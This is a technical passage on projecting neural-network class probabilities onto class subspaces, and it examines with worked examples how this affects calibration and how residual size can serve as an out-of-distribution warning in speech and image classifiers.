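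Dighe and colleagues evaluated dictionary projection by word and senone errors, and Luyet and colleagues evaluated low-rank representation by top-class accuracy and word errors. The 2017 eigenposterior paper by Dighe and colleagues reports only word error rates. None of the three papers reports an ECE, log loss or Brier score on familiar or shifted speech, so they provide no direct evidence that projection makes probabilities more reliable. VarDeepPCA and the search for subspace coefficients did lower the ECE on shifted images, but neither simply projects the original probabilities.

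Papers on other corrections for shifted inputs do measure calibration. *NEO* (2025), which re-centres a network's features on new data, uses accuracy and ECE as its two measures. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) reports that, at the strongest level of image corruption, the best versions of its method had a lower average ECE than the strongest earlier methods. Still, the lack of calibration measures in the speech papers is not unusual. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on models for satellite images and found no calibration measure in any of them.

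### The pull towards the predicted class

In the four-class example, projection with the first class's subspace changed the network's output from (0.45, 0.15, 0.35, 0.05) to (0.67, 0.22, 0.05, 0.05). This is an improvement if the first class is correct, but if the third class is correct, it cuts the correct class's probability from 0.35 to 0.05 and raises the first class's from 0.45 to 0.67.

| Measure | Network output | After projection |
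|---|---|---|
| Log loss if the first class is correct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Log loss if the third class is correct | 1.05 | 2.96 |
| Brier score if the first class is correct | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if the third class is correct | 0.65 | 1.40 |

A wrong choice raises the loss much more than a right one lowers it. If only these two classes can be correct, projection lowers the average log loss only when the first class is right in more than 83% of such frames. For the Brier score, the threshold is 72%. If the network's own four probabilities were accurate, projection would raise the average log loss from 1.16 to 1.59.

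A short derivation gives the general rule. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the residual of the centred log output, measured from the subspace of the predicted class $k$. Projection subtracts $\mathbf{r}$ from the log output, and the final normalisation shifts all the logarithms equally. For any rival class $j$, this gives

$$\ln\frac{\hat p_k}{\hat p_j} = \ln\frac{p_k}{p_j} + (r_j - r_k)$$

Projection therefore raises the predicted class's odds against every rival class with a larger entry in the residual. These rivals have more probability than in class $k$'s usual pattern, and they include any serious competitor. In the example, the residual is (−0.36, −0.36, 1.95, 0). Its third entry exceeds its first by 2.31, so the odds of the first class against the third grow about tenfold, from 1.3 to 13.

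The rule also shows why projection does not correct a confident mistake. If the output already lies in the wrong class's subspace, the residual is zero and projection leaves the output unchanged. An output of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) is not exactly in the first class's subspace, but projection still gives about (0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The confidence falls slightly because the output was more extreme than the class's usual pattern, but the drop is far too small to correct the prediction if the true class is the third.

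A dictionary can represent an uncertain prediction by mixing atoms from both classes, but a penalty strong enough to leave only the first class's atom would cause the same error as the linear projection.

Under distribution shift, projection can remove a useful drop in confidence. For example, noise might lower a network's confidence on some frames from 0.67 to 0.45. If accuracy also falls to 45%, the network is still calibrated on those frames, and projecting its outputs back to 0.67 makes it overconfident by 22 percentage points. If accuracy stays at 67%, the network is underconfident by 22 points and the same projection corrects it. The outputs could be identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires labelled data from the new conditions.

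*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measures the ECE separately for right and wrong predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using a network that TENT adapts during use. Accuracy is 1 in every bin for right predictions and 0 for wrong ones, so the ECE is 1 minus the average confidence for right predictions and the average confidence itself for wrong ones. Both errors rose as the corruption got stronger, so right predictions became less confident and wrong ones more confident. Projection towards the predicted class could restore confidence in the right predictions, but it would leave confident wrong predictions uncorrected and make less confident wrong ones more confident.

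### The residual as a warning

Projection discards the residual, but the size of the residual indicates how unlike the training data an output is. A user can instead keep the original output and trust it less when the residual is large, without having to guess the correct output.

Mallidi, Ogawa and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoder based multi-stream combination for noise robust speech recognition*, tested this idea on a speech network. They trained an autoencoder with a 24-number code on the network's outputs for 14 hours of clean speech, then ran it on recordings with street noise, restaurant noise, other microphones and similar changes. For each speaker in each of 14 conditions, they compared the average reconstruction error with the word error rate. The correlation over these 112 points was 0.82 when the autoencoder worked on transformed outputs from before the softmax, and 0.61 when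 it worked on the logarithms of phoneme probabilities, which lose some detail by merging the senones.

A correlation of 0.82 is strong, but it is between averages over many frames. Much of it may come from the difference between easy and hard recording conditions, so it doesn't show that the residual can be used to identify individual wrong frames.

Mallidi and colleagues also used the residual to combine two recognisers, one using short-term and the other long-term sound features. At each frame, they weighted each recogniser's posterior vector in inverse proportion to its reconstruction error. Errors of 2 and 6, for example, would give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares the resulting word error rates, in percent, with those from entropy-based weights.

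| Test speech | Better single recogniser | Entropy weights | Residual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Added noise | 41.6 | 37.5 | 36.0 |
| Different microphone | 17.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| Noise and different microphone | 59.0 | 56.8 | 54.4 |

Residual weights did best in every mismatched condition, but entropy weights did slightly better on clean speech. The microphone result is the most informative because entropy weights made recognition worse there than the better recogniser alone. On real recordings of Tok Pisin speech, residual weights beat the better recogniser in five of six settings. They did slightly worse on street recordings (44.2% against 43.8%), although the paper claims a general improvement.

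A residual computed from log posteriors needs its average entry subtracted before its length is measured, because adding the same number to every logarithm changes the length but not the probabilities. Without this subtraction, the ambiguous output in the four-class example has a residual of length 2.0, and the output with a confidence of 0.97 has one of length 3.0, although projection hardly changes that output. Subtracting the average gives lengths of 1.9 and 0.3, which match the sizes of the actual corrections.

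### What the last layer hides

The output layer discards some information that could warn of an unusual input. If the logits are $Wh + b$, any component of the features $h$ that is perpendicular to every row of $W$ has no effect on the logits. An input can therefore produce very unusual features but an ordinary posterior vector.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined both sources of information for image classifiers. Their method finds the main subspace of the training features and measures the length of each new image's residual. It multiplies this length by a constant $\alpha$ and adds the result to the logits as if it belonged to one more class, "unfamiliar". The softmax probability of that class is the warning score:

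$$v = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}}$$

The score rises with the residual and falls when the ordinary logits are large. The usual measure of such scores is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. The table gives AUROCs in percent for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

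| Unfamiliar images | Average residual length | Low top probability | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 79.8 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| Photographs selected to fool detectors | 5.16 | 57.1 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Varied everyday photographs | 5.04 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Plant and animal species | 4.65 | 87.9 | 76.8 | 89.3 |

The residual alone works very well on textures, which have the largest residuals. On the species photographs it does worse than the top probability, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those residuals are too small to contain much information. The combination does better than either part on all four collections. But the score $v$ is not a calibrated probability that an image is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that the extra logit equals the largest ordinary logit on average over the training images. When the two are equal, $v$ can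 be close to one half, but no higher, even for a perfectly familiar image.

Newer detectors change how they learn or measure the residual. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, trained an autoencoder on the features of medical images and scored each residual as

$$\mathbf{r}^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{r}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of residuals on familiar images. A deviation of 1 adds 100 to the score in a direction where the variance is normally 0.01, but only 0.25 where it is normally 4. On tissue slides from other scanners, this raised the AUROC from 86.5% for the plain residual length to 93.4%. On children's chest X-rays, with adults' as the familiar images, it rose from 92.7% to 94.0%.

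*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) learns two subspaces, one for familiar features and one for those of a large collection of other images. It decides whether to flag a new image as unfamiliar by comparing how well each subspace reconstructs it. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the AUROC was 91.1%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PCA reconstruction error. The second subspace contributed little of this gain, since a version trained and tested with only the familiar subspace reached 90.6%. Fine-tuning the network contributed more, since the two subspaces reached 88.2% when the network was frozen.

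Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 warning scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Residual and reconstruction scores were among the leaders on fine-tuned vision transformers, but other scores mostly did better on convolutional networks. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best on both kinds of network for finding mistakes on familiar images. A user who wants to catch both unfamiliar inputs and mistakes on familiar ones therefore needs the confidence as well as the residual.

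They also tried projecting each image's features onto the subspace of its predicted class. On convolutional networks, this made PCA reconstruction error a better warning in all 32 comparisons, but it significantly worsened a score based on class prototypes. On the transformers, it improved a gradient-based score in 25 of 32 comparisons. The comparisons measured how well the scores rank inputs, so they don't show whether the projected probabilities were calibrated. They do suggest that the predicted class's subspace can provide a useful warning even when using it to correct predictions is risky.

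### When the assumptions fail

A new class has no subspace of its own, so projection moves its outputs towards a known class. The residual shows this only if the new class looks different enough. Shen and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 93.6% for images far from the training classes and 88.5% for nearby ones, and an earlier kernel-based reconstruction method fell from 93.8% to 81.3%. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained on some types of skin lesion and tested on others, the AUROC was 59.2%, close to chance. They had only 1,535 training images for that task, which may explain part of the failure, but eight other methods did no better.

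Changes in class frequencies are harder to detect because, under pure label shift, individual residuals contain no sign of them. Projection can also interfere with the usual correction. If the third class in the example has become three times as common relative to the first, the correct odds of the first class against the third are 0.45 to 1.05, and the prediction should change to the third class. Applying the same correction after projection gives odds of 0.67 to 0.16, so the prediction wrongly remains the first class.

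Errors that follow a pattern may leave a large residual or none. If a speaker's accent makes one vowel sound like another, the network may produce a normal output for the wrong vowel, leaving no residual to detect. If reverberation mixes two sounds that often occur together, the result resembles a normal border frame, whereas an unusual combination should leave a larger residual. Mallidi and colleagues' microphone result shows that a consistent distortion can be detected on average, but it doesn't show that every distorted frame can be.

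An adversary can choose an input that makes the output look normal. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that changed images drastically while confining the change in their features to the part that the logits ignore. The images no longer resembled any training image, but the network stayed confident. A residual of the features might reveal such a change, but a residual of the outputs can't. On the photographs selected to fool detectors, the feature residual raised the AUROC from 57.1% to 81.6%, which partly supports this. But those photographs are a fixed collection, and an attacker who knows about the residual test could search for inputs that pass it as well.

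The warning can be misleading if the subspace was learned from poor outputs. If the subspace or dictionary has learned a common mistake, as may have happened with AMI's distant recordings, a new output with that mistake will have a small residual. A correct output could have a larger residual because it lacks that mistake. Comparing a sample of the training outputs with reliable labels would reveal the problem, but comparing residuals would not.

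### A safer order of operations

These failures suggest an order in which to combine a warning, a projection and a recalibration:

1. Compute the residual from the original output, and from the features if they are available. Store it along with the original output and its confidence.
2. Abstain when the residual is too large, or pass the input to a person or another system.
3. Project the remaining outputs only if labelled examples show that this lowers their log loss.
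4. Recalibrate the projected outputs, using examples that have gone through the same steps.

The residual has to be computed before the projection, because a linear projection removes it. Projecting an output a second time changes nothing, so a residual computed afterwards would always be zero and every output would pass the test.

A simple rule, suggested by Di Salvo and colleagues, is to abstain when an input's residual exceeds the 95th percentile of residuals on familiar validation data. By construction, this rejects about 5% of familiar inputs, but it misses many unfamiliar ones. At the equivalent setting on ImageNet, 41% of unfamiliar images passed Wang and colleagues' test on average, and 36% passed Shen and colleagues'. Adding a confidence threshold helps with ordinary errors but can fail badly under shift. Under the heaviest cloud, Lehmann and colleagues' confidence rule kept nearly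 all the satellite images, although most of the predictions were wrong.

Projection changes an output most when the residual is large, which is also when the subspace is least likely to apply. Outputs with tiny residuals hardly need it. Any benefit should therefore come at medium-sized residuals, which a user can check by comparing log loss before and after projection within bands of residual size. A user could also compromise by removing only part of the residual. Removing half of it in the four-class example gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06), which still favours the first class but gives the third a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.05. The best share to remove could be fitted on labelled examples, just as a temperature is.

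Recalibration has to follow projection because a temperature fitted to confidences of 0.45 may not suit confidences of 0.67. Projected outputs have no logits, but temperature scaling can use log probabilities instead. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, does this so that it can compare methods on any classifier. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor, worked much better with log probabilities than with raw logits, which never improved on the uncalibrated model. This is probably because raw logits contain an arbitrary constant for each input, which cancels in the softmax unless the logits have been multiplied by different factors.

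Rounding and sparse coding can both set a class's probability to exactly zero, and temperature scaling cannot raise it again. Mixing in a small share of the overall class frequencies, such as 1%, before temperature scaling keeps every probability above zero.

Even perfect recalibration can't recover distinctions that projection has erased. In the example, (0.45, 0.15, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.72, 0.24, 0.02, 0.02) both become (0.67, 0.22, 0.05, 0.05), because the retained direction depends only on the ratio between the first two classes. If the prediction is right half the time for the first, ambiguous output and 95% of the time for the second, clear one, and both are equally common, the best single confidence is 0.725, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. Fitting separate temperatures for small and large residuals would give the two outputs different confidences, which is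 another reason to store the residual.

The calibration examples should come from the new conditions. A user without labels from those conditions could use a method such as the expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues. In their simulations with three classes, the largest errors in whole-vector calibration usually occurred where two classes shared most of the probability about equally, and the loss reduced those errors. Choosing the wrong subspace also does the most damage to these outputs. Because the method retrains the network, the user would have to learn the subspaces again afterwards.

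A fair test would compare a system's original and projected outputs on shifted data, each with and without recalibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and the ECE only as a secondary one, and the same choice would suit this comparison. If projection helps only before recalibration, it has probably done little more than change the sharpness of the probabilities, which a single temperature parameter could have done with much less computation.
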